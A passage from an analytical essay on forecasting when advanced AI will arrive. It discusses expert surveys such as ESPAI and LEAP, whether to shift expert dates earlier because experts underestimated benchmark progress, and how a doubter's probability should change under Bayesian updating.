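The Forecasting Research Institute also found that domain experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, so the LEAP results aren't isolated. If experts keep underestimating AI, one could argue that readers should move the experts' dates earlier. A simple correction is to assume that everything will take half as long as the experts say. ESPAI's 2042, which was 18 years away in 2024, would then become 2033.

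This correction changes when a cumulative curve rises, but not how high it gets. If F(t) is an expert's original probability t years from now, the corrected one is F(2t). The patient expert and the doubter from the earlier example both gave advanced AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2066. With everything happening twice as fast, both reach 30% in 2046. The patient expert's 50% year moves from 2100 to 2063, but the doubter still has no 50% year because his curve never rises above 30%. Correcting an error about speed can't by itself turn a below-even-odds answer into an early date if the expert doubts that the event will ever happen.

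Fast progress might give the doubter a reason to raise his probability that advanced AI will ever arrive. He gives current approaches a 30% chance of leading to advanced AI, or odds of 3 to 7, and thinks nothing else will lead to it. Suppose the recent benchmark results were twice as likely if current approaches will succeed as if they will eventually stall. His odds should then double to 6 to 7, or about 46%. He would need results about 2.3 times as likely under success as under failure to reach even odds.

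The main dispute is over how much more likely the results are if current approaches will succeed than if they will fail. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who at one point had a median date for AGI of around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued publicly for timelines of several decades. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how strongly they treat benchmark scores as evidence of progress towards HLMI. Someone who expects high benchmark scores whether or not machines will ever replace all workers learns almost nothing from them, and can leave a 30% answer at 30%.

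There are good reasons for such caution. RE-Bench tasks give quick feedback and involve little parallel work, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code. Such benchmarks also leave out most physical work, which HLMI and FAOL include. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of researchers thought that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. On their view, better scores with existing methods may be of little help in predicting whether or when that breakthrough will come.

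The revenue result is harder to dismiss in this way, because customers pay for systems that are useful to them. The AI Digest's forecasters underestimated revenue growth more than progress on any benchmark. But revenue can grow very quickly while machines take over only some tasks. The result is evidence against the view that AI would remain a curiosity, but much weaker evidence against the view that a few occupations will always need a human.

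The case for earlier dates is therefore stronger for experts who expect advanced AI after a long wait than for those who doubt it will come at all. ESPAI's data can't separate the two groups, so a reader who moves the whole median earlier also assigns earlier dates to experts whose doubts were not about timing.

The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to identify the most accurate panelists in its LEAP survey and see what they believe about other topics. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate on the questions for 2025, so giving more weight to the accurate forecasters would probably have changed the group's date very little. The institute could make the same comparison using each LEAP panelist's probability of AGI before 2100, which would show whether those who were right about benchmarks also have less doubt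 that AGI will arrive.
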